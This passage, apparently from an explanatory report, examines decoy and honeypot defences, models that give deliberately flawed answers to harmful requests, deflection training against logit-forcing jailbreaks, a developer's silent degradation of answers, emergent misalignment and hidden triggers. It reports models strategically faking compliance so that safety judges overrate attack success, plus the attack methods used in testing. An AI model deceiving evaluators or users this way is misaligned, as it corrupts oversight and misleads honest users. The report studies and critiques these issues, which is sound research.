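None of these studies measured the effects on honest users whose requests are flagged by mistake. Soosahabi and Namsani acknowledge that they did not study the effects on ordinary users, but point out that the same false flags lead to decoys and refusals. Decoys would therefore affect as many people as refusals, but each person would receive a misleading answer instead of a refusal.

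Zhao and colleagues write that ProAct does not make models less useful. Their evidence is that scores were identical with and without ProAct on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about things like length and format. ProAct responds to refusals, and a model has little reason to refuse such requests, so ProAct would hardly ever have acted in this test. It would also replace false refusals with decoys. If ProAct were attached to Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, people asking the harmless biology questions that Claude wrongly refused in BioTIER would receive emoji or plausible nonsense instead of a refusal.

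HoneyTrap's evaluation comes closer to measuring factual quality. Li and colleagues scored answers in 100 harmless conversations, and the average for accuracy and reliability ranged from 7.66 for Llama 3.1 to 8.63 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But they give no scores for the same models without HoneyTrap, so readers can't tell whether HoneyTrap made the answers worse. Most of the conversations were also extended from standard tasks such as writing and coding, and few of these are likely to be wrongly flagged as attacks.

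In *Active Honeypot Guardrail System*, Wu, Wang and Liao (2025) report that a system that asks suspicious users leading questions defended successfully in 98% of cases, compared with 20% for GPT-4o's own safeguards. Their test data contains no safe requests, as they state, so a system that treated everyone as an attacker would have scored 100%.

To fill this gap, researchers could collect harmless requests that a detector wrongly flags, send them to a system that refuses and to one that returns decoys, and count the false statements in each set of answers. The results would probably depend on the kind of decoy. Meaningless code wastes the user's time but contains no false dose or waiting time. HoneyTrap's technical-sounding replies could be worse, since an honest reader may not realise they are useless.

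Soosahabi and Namsani suggest that decoys suit settings where only AI agents interact, because the system can handle suspicious exchanges without directly confusing a person. They suggest that people may still need a clear refusal. But an agent usually works for somebody, so if a filter wrongly flags an honest agent's request, the agent may act on the decoy or pass it on to its user as a finding.

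## Making the model itself give misleading answers

A decoy system has to detect an attack before it can mislead the attacker. A model can also give misleading answers without a separate component, and some leading models do so although nobody seems to have trained them to. Researchers have since trained models to do this deliberately, and Anthropic briefly built something like it into a commercial service. The main risk is that a model which learns to mislead attackers will also mislead people who ask harmless questions.

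### Misleading answers that nobody ordered

Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that some models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is subtly wrong or useless. They call this strategic dishonesty. For example, a model asked how to make a poison might give a confident, technical procedure that could never work.

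To find out which models would give misleading answers, researchers sent more than 80 models a set of clearly harmful requests. A system prompt told each model that it couldn't be honest, helpful and harmless all at once. It could give up honesty by writing a fake answer, helpfulness by refusing, or harmlessness by answering truthfully. The prompt included an example of each option and balanced arguments for all three. Each model reasoned in a scratchpad, chose an option and then wrote its reply.

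Many leading models gave fake answers when they could have refused. Behavior varied even between models from one company: Panfilov and colleagues report that Grok-3 almost never faked, while Grok-3-mini and Grok-4 often did. They tested whether the kind of preference training, reasoning before answering, or a general tendency to lie explained the pattern, and none did. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes but weren't clearly more likely to write them. The correlation between capability and the tendency to fake was 0.21 across 41 models, which could easily be chance.

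The prompt suggested lying, so these choices show what a model will do when given that option. They don't measure how often models lie in ordinary conversations.

A wrong answer about a poison could also come from ignorance. To check for this, the team rewrote mathematics problems with a harmful theme (EvilMath) and a harmless one (UnicornMath), keeping each problem's structure the same. If a model solves the harmless version but gets the harmful one wrong, it probably doesn't lack the skill. The team then steered the models along and against a direction in their activations associated with dishonesty. Without steering, about 52% of the EvilMath answers were wrong in this way. Steering against the direction reduced the share to 5% and steering along it raised the share to 96%, which would be unlikely if the errors came from failed arithmetic.

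The team told models to write answers that looked harmful but contained deliberate flaws, then gave them to eight judges, including HarmBench and Llama Guard. The fakes fooled every judge that read only the text, and those written by more capable models did so more often. StrongREJECT and HarmScore are supposed to check whether an answer is useful as well as whether the model complied, but they failed too, even when run with GPT-5-mini. Llama Guard seemed to do best only because it misses many harmful answers of every kind.

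The measured attack success rate can therefore be too high. If 100 attempts produce 40 answers that look harmful and 30 of them are fake, the measured rate is 40% but the real rate is 10%. A developer who compared this model's measured rate with that of a model that never fakes answers might choose the less safe one.

Probes did better than the judges. The team trained them on activations recorded while a model stated facts under honest or dishonest instructions. On three models of about 32 billion parameters, the probes flagged at least 99.6% of the fake answers and 0.5% to 4.8% of answers to ordinary instructions. But the two groups of answers also differ in subject, since only the fakes concern something harmful. EvilMath is a stricter test because its correct and faked answers share a theme. There, the probes' average F1 score was 49 out of 100, compared with 47 for GPT-5 reading the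 models' chains of thought, although the probes averaged above 75 on the larger models. (F1 is high only if a detector catches most lies and raises few false alarms.)

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reports similarly strong results for Llama 3.3 70B. A probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses when its threshold was set to flag 1% of unrelated chats. The paper still calls this insufficient as a robust defence.

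A developer can also use a system prompt to make a model produce such fakes. When Panfilov and colleagues instructed Qwen3-32B this way to mislead attackers, an automated attack found prompts that its judge scored as successful. The probe classified 96% of the resulting answers as fakes. The team warns that this could give developers a false sense of security and that the lying might spread to other subjects.

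### Training a model to answer a different question

*Strategic Deflection* (Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer a harmless question close to the harmful one. If asked how to kill someone, such a model might give advice on self-defence, which evades the question but can still be true.

The method defends against attackers who control how the model selects tokens. At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Anyone who runs the model's weights, or uses an interface that exposes the logits, can raise the scores for "Sure, here is" and lower those for "I cannot". Rachidy and colleagues' test attack, LogitsTrap, forces the reply to begin with a promise of a step-by-step guide and suppresses words typical of refusals. A model trained only to refuse then cannot express the refusal.

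GPT-4o turned each of 100 harmful instructions into a harmless question. For example, a request for ideas for stealing from a museum became a question about the security measures museums use. For each instruction, another model wrote pairs of replies with the same compliant opening, such as "Sure, here is a breakdown". In the museum example, the preferred reply described museum security, and the rejected one described how a thief should prepare. With 34 different openings, this gave 3,400 pairs. Because both replies in a pair open identically, the model being trained can only learn from what follows the opening.

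For a harmful prompt p, a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, the training minimises

L = −log σ(β log π(y⁺|p) − β log π(y⁻|p)) − λ log π(y⁺|p).

Here π is the probability the model gives to a reply, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), and β and λ are settings. The first term falls as the deflection becomes more likely relative to the harmful reply. The second falls only if the deflection itself becomes more likely. This requirement seems to matter a great deal. With ordinary direct preference optimization on Llama 3.2, LogitsTrap still succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 9% for the team's method. A model can meet the objective of ordinary preference training by making both replies less likely, as long as the harmful reply's probability falls further.

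The table shows each measure before and after the training. The TruthfulQA column uses a 100-question version of the test.

| Model | LogitsTrap success | Open refusals of direct harmful requests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93% → 35% | 99.6% → 98.0% | 45% → 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89% → 9% | 95.8% → 85.6% | 48% → 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% → 13% | 93.3% → 92.1% | 66% → 72% |

On Llama 2, the attack still succeeded 59% of the time after the earlier method of training a model to recover from a bad start. The refusal figures need careful reading because they count replies that contain refusal phrases. The original Mistral used such phrases in 93% of its replies, yet Gemini classified 36% as harmful, so at least 29% contained a refusal phrase and were still judged harmful.

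An honest user of such a model should seldom receive a deflection, because someone typing into a chat window can't alter the logits, and the trained models still openly refused most harmful requests that arrived without an attack. However, Llama 3.2 openly refused only 86% of direct requests after training. The other 14% received harmless text instead of a refusal.

The training didn't make the models less truthful on general questions. The TruthfulQA gains, on 100 questions, are too small to count as an improvement, and general knowledge scores fell by one or two points. But none of the tests included harmless questions close to dangerous subjects. A museum's head of security who asks how thieves choose a target might get a list of alarm systems instead, which would be annoying but easier to notice than a false answer.

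### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, the company disclosed that it would limit the model's help with developing frontier language models. For cybersecurity and biology, users would see a notice when a weaker model took over. But according to the passage Willison quotes, the safeguards for frontier model development would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 itself would keep answering.

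The system card named three ways of making the answers worse. If an engineer asks for help speeding up the training of a large model, Anthropic could change the prompt, perhaps by adding an instruction to keep the answer general. It could steer the activations to make the answer less effective. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of additional or existing weights and leaves the rest unchanged. An operator can load these weights only for flagged requests, so even this method doesn't require training the model that everyone else uses to mislead.

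Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would get a weakened answer (0.03 / 0.1). If they sent ten times the average, at least 3% would. Anthropic did not estimate how many of the affected requests would be false flags.

The company justified this by saying that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. It wrote that enforcing the rule through safeguards would avoid accelerating "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

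One of the two main objections concerned honesty. As Fortune (2026) describes it, critics thought a tool should either do what users ask or tell them it won't. The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, and others called the policy "secret sabotage". Publishing the policy in the system card didn't answer this objection, since users still got no notice when it affected them.

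The other objection was about who should be allowed to use the strongest model for AI research. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a company worried about AI speeding up its own development should stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else have it. The frontier then wouldn't advance, he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune. This objection applies equally to a limit that users can see.

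Anthropic conceded the first objection within about two days. It apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8. Programs that call the model would also receive a reason. The company warned that the visible version would cause more false positives. One likely reason is that people can test a visible safeguard until they find what gets past it, so it has to block more. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction.

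Anthropic has kept the restriction in its current models, as one of their visible fallbacks.

The episode shows that a large developer considered silent degradation practical. It provides little evidence about whether the method works, because the episode lasted only a couple of days and Anthropic published no measurements of how much worse the answers became.

### What else a model learns from wrong answers

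Training a model to give bad answers on one subject can change its behaviour on others. In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests paired with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. In conversations unrelated to programming, the resulting model argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when the user had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes.

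*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) later measured dishonesty more directly in models fine-tuned on correct and incorrect answers in medicine, mathematics and programming. Models trained on severely wrong medical answers had a deception rate of 34.46, against 22.16 for those trained on normal medical answers. The paper calls this an increase of nearly 35%, but it is about 55% relative to the lower figure.

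*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that mixing 1% to 5% misaligned examples into otherwise clean training data made models substantially more dishonest, including on unrelated subjects. This matters for misdirection because safety examples usually make up a small part of a developer's training data. Diluting the wrong answers with many good ones would reduce the effect but might not remove it.

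Research on persona vectors connects such training to hallucination. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations associated with a trait. Researchers find it much as they find the refusal direction, by comparing answers that show the trait with answers that don't. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines the hallucination trait as making up facts to seem more knowledgeable when the model lacks information.

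In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on several sets of flawed answers, including bad medical advice and faulty mathematics. Many of these sets made the models hallucinate more on other subjects. Models hallucinated more when training had shifted their activations further along the hallucination vector. This is the best available evidence that teaching a model to state falsehoods makes it state more of them elsewhere.

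In all of these experiments, the people asking for code or medical advice in the training data had done nothing wrong, so a model could learn from the examples to harm or deceive its users in general. Training a model to mislead only poisoners teaches it something different, closer to what it learns from examples where a teacher had asked for the code. Panfilov and colleagues found that a general tendency to lie didn't explain which models faked harmful answers, which fits with this. But neither result shows what happens when a developer deliberately trains a model to mislead poisoners.

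### Wrong answers only for harmful requests

*Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to that test. Its honeypots are useless answers to harmful requests. For example, one tells a user who wants to write malware to tap the left Ctrl key three times and then the right one three times. Four common judges flagged most of these answers as harmful, but human reviewers gave them an average of 1.5 for practical usefulness on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.4 for real harmful answers.

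The training penalises the model for giving a high probability to either a real harmful answer or a honeypot, but it also teaches the model to prefer the honeypot if it produces one of them. An attacker who defeats the refusal should then get nonsense more often than real help.

Let s be the average log-probability per token that the model gives to a reply. In a typical setting, the model receives a penalty of (5 + s)² whenever s is above −5. The preference between the two replies adds

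−log σ(β[s(honeypot) − s(harmful) − m]).

Suppose β = 2, the margin m is 0.5, and s is −5 for the honeypot and −4 for the harmful answer. The harmful answer's penalty is 1. The bracket is −5 + 4 − 0.5 = −1.5, so the preference term is about 3.05. If training lowers the harmful answer's score to −7, its penalty disappears, the bracket becomes 1.5 and the preference term falls to about 0.05, even though the honeypot is no more likely than before.

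Simko and colleagues added honeypots to two existing defences. The threshold defence uses only penalties like the one above, and circuit breaking disrupts the activations that go with harmful answers. They then attacked the models with a program that learns from each attempt. The table gives the results without and with honeypots. "Usable help" means that a stricter judge, instructed to look for practical guidance, found some in the answer.

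| Model and defence | Attacks that succeeded (average of four judges) | Attacks that gave usable help | TruthfulQA, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, threshold | 78.6% → 59.9% | 58.1% → 32.2% | 48.4 → 49.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breaking | 47.4% → 54.6% | 12.7% → 20.0% | 45.2 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, threshold | 74.0% → 53.0% | 59.5% → 39.0% | 61.7 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, circuit breaking | 72.8% → 55.1% | 44.4% → 8.3% | 60.7 → 58.9 |

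Honeypots reduced usable help in three of the four cases and increased it in the other. Some of the reduction came from the model openly refusing more often. With circuit breaking on Qwen3, human reviewers counted refusals in 57% of the replies with honeypots and 25% of those without. Against a stronger attack that requires access to the model, honeypots helped in only one of the four cases.

TruthfulQA scores rose in three cases and fell slightly in the fourth. On the other general tests, which covered school science, common sense, mathematics and broad knowledge, no score fell by more than about 1.5 points. So training these small models on wrong answers to harmful requests didn't noticeably increase their false statements about ordinary subjects. This encouraging result is quite different from the results with wrong medical answers.

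The evidence has two large gaps. Simko and colleagues mention emergent misalignment as a concern but didn't test for it, so they could have missed a change in how the models behave outside factual questions. They also didn't test harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about an overdose. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, which have little to do with malware or poisons.

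The stricter judge found practical guidance in 36% of the honeypots, although the model that wrote them had instructions to include none. Misleading attackers may also conflict with protecting honest users. On Llama 3, more realistic honeypots worked better. Of the answers that one judge considered harmful, all contained usable help with the least realistic honeypots, but only 47% did with the most realistic ones. On Qwen3 there was no clear pattern. However, a realistic wrong answer could mislead an honest user, whereas they would recognise the advice about the Ctrl key as nonsense at once.

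### Keeping the behaviour contained

A developer who wants a model to mislead only attackers can give the behaviour a trigger, a condition that separates attackers' requests from all others. Betley and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular marker. About half of the model's answers to their main test questions were misaligned when the marker was present, compared with fewer than one in a thousand when it was absent. A fixed marker can therefore contain the behaviour very well, at least in their tests.

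A harmful request is a far less definite trigger than a marker. Even with Xue and colleagues' better training examples, Llama 3 refused 59% of difficult harmless prompts. If it had learned to give wrong answers instead of refusals, and had misjudged the same prompts, it would have answered all of them wrongly. Simko and colleagues' method should be safer, because the model learns to refuse first and produces a honeypot mainly when an attack has defeated the refusal.

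Training can also create triggers that nobody planned. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator in the second film. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the model adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in the first film, which is set in that year. A developer checking the training data would have found only good behaviour. By analogy, a model trained to mislead poisoners might react to a word or setting common in its training examples, and ordinary tests could easily miss this reaction.

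Another possible safeguard is to give a reason for the behaviour in the training data. Training on insecure code caused no broad misalignment when the users in the examples had asked for it as teaching material, even though the code had the same flaws as the rest. For misdirection, each training example could include an instruction saying that this person is attacking the system and that a harmless fake will protect others. The model would then be less likely to learn that deceiving users is normal. This seems promising, but the teaching examples involved no deception, since the users asked for flawed code and knew it was flawed. Misdirection would still deceive the user, and nobody seems to have tested whether giving a good reason stops that behaviour from spreading equally well.

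Chen and colleagues added the persona vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during training and removed it afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training built less of it into the weights. This limited the growth of hallucination and other bad traits while largely preserving general ability. A developer might use this method to teach misdirection without making the model hallucinate more, though it could also weaken the misdirection.

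Monitoring a model after training would be of limited help. If the model rarely deceived ordinary users, most of a probe's alarms would probably be false, as with a filter that looks for rare attacks. Reviewers who read enough flagged answers could still notice that ordinary users were being deceived, but only if they knew the subject well enough to recognise a subtle error.

### Models trained to censor

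Some developers already train models to avoid or distort certain subjects for political reasons, and millions of people use those models. China requires public chatbots to follow the government's line. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32%, while the GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3%.

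The Chinese models also made more errors in some cases when they did answer. DeepSeek's answers were inaccurate 22% of the time, while no American model exceeded 10%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

That answer could be misdirection or a hallucination. A developer may have trained the model to avoid the truth about Liu. But censors had already removed a great deal about him from the Chinese internet, so the model may have hallucinated because its training data contained little about him. The comparison can't separate these causes, and models from different companies also differ in size, age and quality, so it doesn't show that training a model to censor makes it less accurate.

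CrowdStrike, an American security company, found in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 could write less secure programs when a request included details that had no bearing on the code, such as where the customer was based. Without such details, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. When the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. The model also refused 45% of requests for software connected with Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so a filter in DeepSeek's service can't explain the results.

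If political training caused the extra flaws, its effects spread in a way that developers of misdirection should worry about. A programmer working for a Tibetan customer would get less secure code without asking a political question or receiving any warning. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to favour the government's views might have given it negative associations with these words, which then affected its code, as in emergent misalignment. It thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have deliberately taught the model to write insecure programs.

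CrowdStrike did not establish the cause. Even without any political training, the model may have learned from its training data that code for certain places or groups tends to be worse. Comparing code from two copies of the model, one trained with the political examples and one without, could settle the question.

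## Dividing the work between model and filter, and testing it

A developer who controls both the model and the system around it can train the model to refuse and also add a filter, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. The developer then has to decide which requests the model should handle and which the filter should handle, and check that the combination works.

### Where the model and the filter differ

| | Refusal trained into the model | Separate filter |
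|---|---|---|
| Context available | The whole conversation | Whatever the operator sends it, which may include account history |
| Updating | More training, then new tests of everything the model does | Minutes for a threshold or a written policy, weeks for a retrained classifier |
| Cost per request | Almost none, unless the model reasons about the policy first | About 1% extra with a good probe, much more with a large guard model |
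| After release or fine-tuning of the weights | Easy to remove, and may weaken by accident | Anyone who runs the weights can leave it out |
| Effect on unflagged answers | Possible, since every answer uses the same weights | None, if it only passes or blocks |
| Visibility of errors | Refusals look like ordinary text | The operator can log, count and review every block |

A filter may have access to a long conversation and still judge it badly. *LongGuard* (2026) sorted 15 guard models by how they fail on long inputs. WildGuard and ShieldGemma failed completely, and several others missed material in the middle of a text. Only gpt-oss-safeguard and PolyGuard handled long inputs well. However, a filter can use reliable information from outside the conversation, such as whether the user has a verified account.

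Filters are easier to change after launch, as Fable 5's biology filter showed. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A new filter can also quickly make a product worse. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with an additional cybersecurity classifier, it scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, about 10 points lower than in June. Mercor, which runs the test, found that results on other professional tasks hardly changed.

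A small filter usually adds little delay. In Abdulkadir's experiment, the classifier took about a tenth of a second per prompt and the main model seven to nine seconds. Giving a filter more computation doesn't always improve it. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) compared a fine-tuned guard model that classified text directly with the same model reasoning first. Reasoning raised its overall accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%. But with the threshold set to flag 1% of safe texts, the model caught 40.0% of the unsafe ones without reasoning and only 13.8% with it.

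This is because reasoning pushed the scores to extremes, even when the verdict was wrong. In one example, the text was a harmless request for a script for a short YouTube video about making money with AI tools. The estimated probability that it was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. No useful threshold can separate a mistake like that from a correct flag.

Users can appeal an error only if someone can find it. According to Anthropic's documentation, when one of its filters blocks a request, the calling program receives a category such as "cyber" and a short explanation. An app developer can count the blocks in each category and send the provider examples of mistaken ones. To count the model's own refusals, the developer has to search the text of its answers.

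Safe completion belongs in the model, because it requires writing part of an answer, and most filters can only pass, block or reroute one. The model is also the better place to handle requests whose meaning depends on the details of a conversation. A filter is better for narrow subjects where a single successful attack could be catastrophic, and for rules that change often or depend on who is asking. If an operator wants to use decoys at all, a separate component is the safer place for them, because the operator can switch it off and doesn't have to train the main model to state falsehoods.

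### A hospital assistant on a rented model

Suppose a hospital builds an assistant for its doctors and nurses on a model it rents over the internet. The hospital can write the system prompt and add its own filter, but it can't change the provider's safety training or filter. Its choice of model may therefore be its most important safety decision.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a set written in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-5 refused none, and two older Claude models refused under 0.5%. On RareBench, which tests the diagnosis of rare diseases from symptoms, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases and the other three models refused none.

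The RareBench prompt had already described the model as a clinical decision support system assisting a specialist physician. When Okonkwo and colleagues removed that description and asked again, Fable 5 answered 104 of the refused cases. A hospital therefore can't count on its system prompt to get legitimate questions past a provider's filter. Okonkwo and colleagues also found no sign that Opus 4.8 had answered any refused question, presumably because they had not set up fallback. If a hospital didn't set it up either, its doctors would get no answer to refused questions.

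These tests came before Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in August. If the refusal rate on MedQA fell by the same 85% as biology fallbacks, it would now be about 2.6%. The hospital would have to repeat the test to find out, and again whenever the provider changed the filter.

Other models rarely refuse medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) asked four models 400 open-ended questions in each of nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, Gemini 3 Flash refused none, and GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall but 2% in Zulu. Even when the average is low, a model may refuse more often for the people who need it most. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused only 10 of 610 conversations about mental health, but the refusals were concentrated on psychiatric medication and on clinicians' requests about patient care.

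The hospital also shouldn't choose a model just because it rarely refuses. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) cites earlier tests that found models may answer harmful medical requests and refuse safe ones. The paper itself deals with a failure that a count of refusals would miss, in which a model that checks treatment recommendations for cancer patients gives a verdict every time but fails to mark the ones that need a specialist's review.

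The hospital's own filter should cover what the provider can't know, such as which questions local rules reserve for a pharmacist. It should pass flagged questions to a named member of staff and tell the user it has done so. If staff ask 5,000 harmless questions a day and the filter wrongly flags 1% of them, the hospital will need someone with time to handle about 50 a day. The filter should not use misdirection, because nearly everyone it flags will be treating a patient.

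Some providers let customers fine-tune a rented model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo this way, and also from an open-weight model. Since even harmless training data can weaken refusals, a hospital that fine-tunes its assistant on old discharge letters would have to repeat the safety tests afterwards.

### An open-weight release

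A developer that publishes a model's weights has full control over training but almost none afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer can't recall the weights or see what people do with them, and that a correction only helps those who choose to install it. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes such models.

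Trained refusals are still worth having, because most people who download a model will never tamper with it. But these refusals won't stop someone determined to remove them. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes were enough to remove such safeguards. Tse and colleagues expect the danger from the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, since running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and skill. But one such group can publish a version without refusals for everyone else to use.

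The developer can publish a guard model along with the main one. This saves work for a school or company that wants a filter, but an attacker will not run it.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems more promising, because an attacker then has to teach the model that material instead of just removing its refusals. But *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) casts doubt on how much this slows an attacker down. It re-examined an earlier claim that filtering the data makes a model resist harmful fine-tuning. The model trained on filtered data needed 150 training updates to reach 60% accuracy on the material the attacker was teaching it, compared with 125 for the model trained on unfiltered data. Just rescaling the unfiltered model's parameters raised its figure to 225, so the small advantage of filtering may have come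 from how the weights were represented rather than from the missing material. Filtering may still keep dangerous knowledge from people who don't fine-tune the model.

A developer should therefore base the decision to release on what the model can do without its refusals. To test this, the developer can remove the refusals, by fine-tuning or by deleting the refusal direction, and measure how much dangerous help the model gives. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter capability limits than for a hosted model, since little can reduce the risk after release.

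The hospital could also run an open-weight model on its own computers. Patient data would then stay in the building, no outside company could change the filter overnight, and the hospital could use probes. But it would have to do all the safety work itself.

### When two layers fail together

In a hosted service, a harmful request has to get past both the model and the filter. Suppose the model complies with 5% of harmful requests and the filter misses 10%. If their failures are independent, the share that gets through is

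0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

But a request that misleads the model may also be harder for the filter to recognise. The calculation should therefore use the filter's miss rate among the requests that the model complies with. If the filter misses half of those, the result is

0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025, or 2.5%,

which is five times as many. The filter's overall score gives no warning of this, because the same 10% miss rate fits very different results.

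| Of 1,000 harmful requests | Independent failures | Filter misses half of the model's failures | Filter misses all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model complies | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Filter misses, among those 50 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| Filter misses, among the other 950 | 95 | 75 | 50 |
| Filter's overall miss rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful answers that reach the user | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% |

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a general formula for two layers that judge the same inputs. If p₁ and p₂ are their failure rates and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets past both is

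P = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

When the two rates are 5% and 10%, the square root is about 0.065, so a correlation of only 0.31 raises P from 0.5% to 2.5%.

It is realistic to assume that the second layer misses half of what the first one misses, at least when both are language models. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested several checks on 560 actions that an AI agent should not be allowed to take, such as deleting a company's database. Two language models each missed 10.5% of these actions, and 5.2% got past both, so the second model missed about half of what the first one missed. If their failures had been independent, 1.1% would have got past both.

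A list of 174 text-matching rules worked much better as a second layer. Alone, the rules missed 13.4% of the actions, more than either model. Combined with one of the models, they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if the two failed independently. An extended set of rules had a miss rate about a fifth lower than the original set. But when Yang added it to groups of three language models, it caught exactly the same missed actions as the original rules. The developer should therefore choose a second layer by how much it catches that the first layer misses, rather than by its score when used alone.

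Yang's test did not include an attacker who adapted to the checks, although anyone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without such an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the actions in one unfamiliar set of cases.

Language models' errors probably overlap partly because some cases are hard for any judge, and similar training may also contribute. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or share features. A guard model from the same family as the main model may therefore miss more of the main model's failures than its own score suggests.

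Adding layers increases false refusals, because any layer can block a request. If the model wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests and the filter wrongly blocks 1%, the system refuses between 2% and 3% of them, depending on how much the mistakes overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around a small model. Measurements of each safeguard alone implied that the whole system would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but it refused 83%. One likely reason is that some safeguards changed the prompt before the next one read it.

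How well a layer works also depends on the attack. In the same experiment, a guard model cut the success rate of one attack from 74% to 3%, but let through 19% of another attack, in which an attacker model rewrote its own prompts.

### A before-and-after test

The developer therefore has to test the assembled system as well as its parts. The basic design runs the same questions through four versions.

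| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | The starting point | Shows whether the filter would be enough on its own |
| After safety tuning | Shows what the tuning changed | Shows what users will actually get |

The "before" model should be the comparison copy described earlier, trained on everything except the safety examples. The system prompt, tools and settings should be the same in all four runs. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compares filters this way, attaching each one in turn to the same agent. It records how often harmful instructions get past the filter and how often they lead to harm. It also records how many safe instructions the filter blocks and how many safe tasks the agent completes.

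Testing the model without the filter shows how much the system depends on the filter. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden actions in 82% of cases, but external checks stopped half of these, so the actions took effect in only 41% of cases. Counting only the actions that took effect would understate by half how often the model attempted them. The blocked attempts would matter if the checks failed or somebody used the model without them.

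The test needs several kinds of request. Harmful ones measure what gets through. Borderline ones, such as the death cap question, measure false refusals where they are most likely. Ordinary requests, preferably sampled from real use, show how often most people would notice the safeguards. The developer should also ask factual questions, including some on subjects close to the forbidden ones, which general tests rarely cover.

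To measure how often both layers fail on the same request, the developer can have the filter record its verdicts on harmful requests without blocking anything. This takes a large test. If the model complies with 50 of 1,000 harmful requests and the filter misses 25 of those 50, the filter's true miss rate on requests the model complies with could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 63%. The share of all harmful requests that get past both layers would then be between 1.8% and 3.2%, even if the 5% compliance rate were exact.

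### How a model can seem more truthful by answering less

Each reply to a factual question should count as correct, wrong, abstained or refused. The following invented results for 1,000 questions show why the categories have to stay separate.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 540 |
| Wrong | 200 | 160 |
| Abstained | 100 | 100 |
| Refused | 0 | 200 |
| Wrong, among the 700 questions that both versions answered | 140 | 160 |

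The tuned model made 20% fewer false statements. On a test that counts every reply without a falsehood as truthful, its score would rise from 80% to 84%. The whole improvement comes from refusing 200 questions, 60 of which the untuned model had answered wrongly. On the 700 questions that both versions answered, the tuned model made 20 more errors. Safety tuning therefore made the remaining answers slightly less accurate, but a developer who looked only at the total would conclude that it had made the model more truthful.

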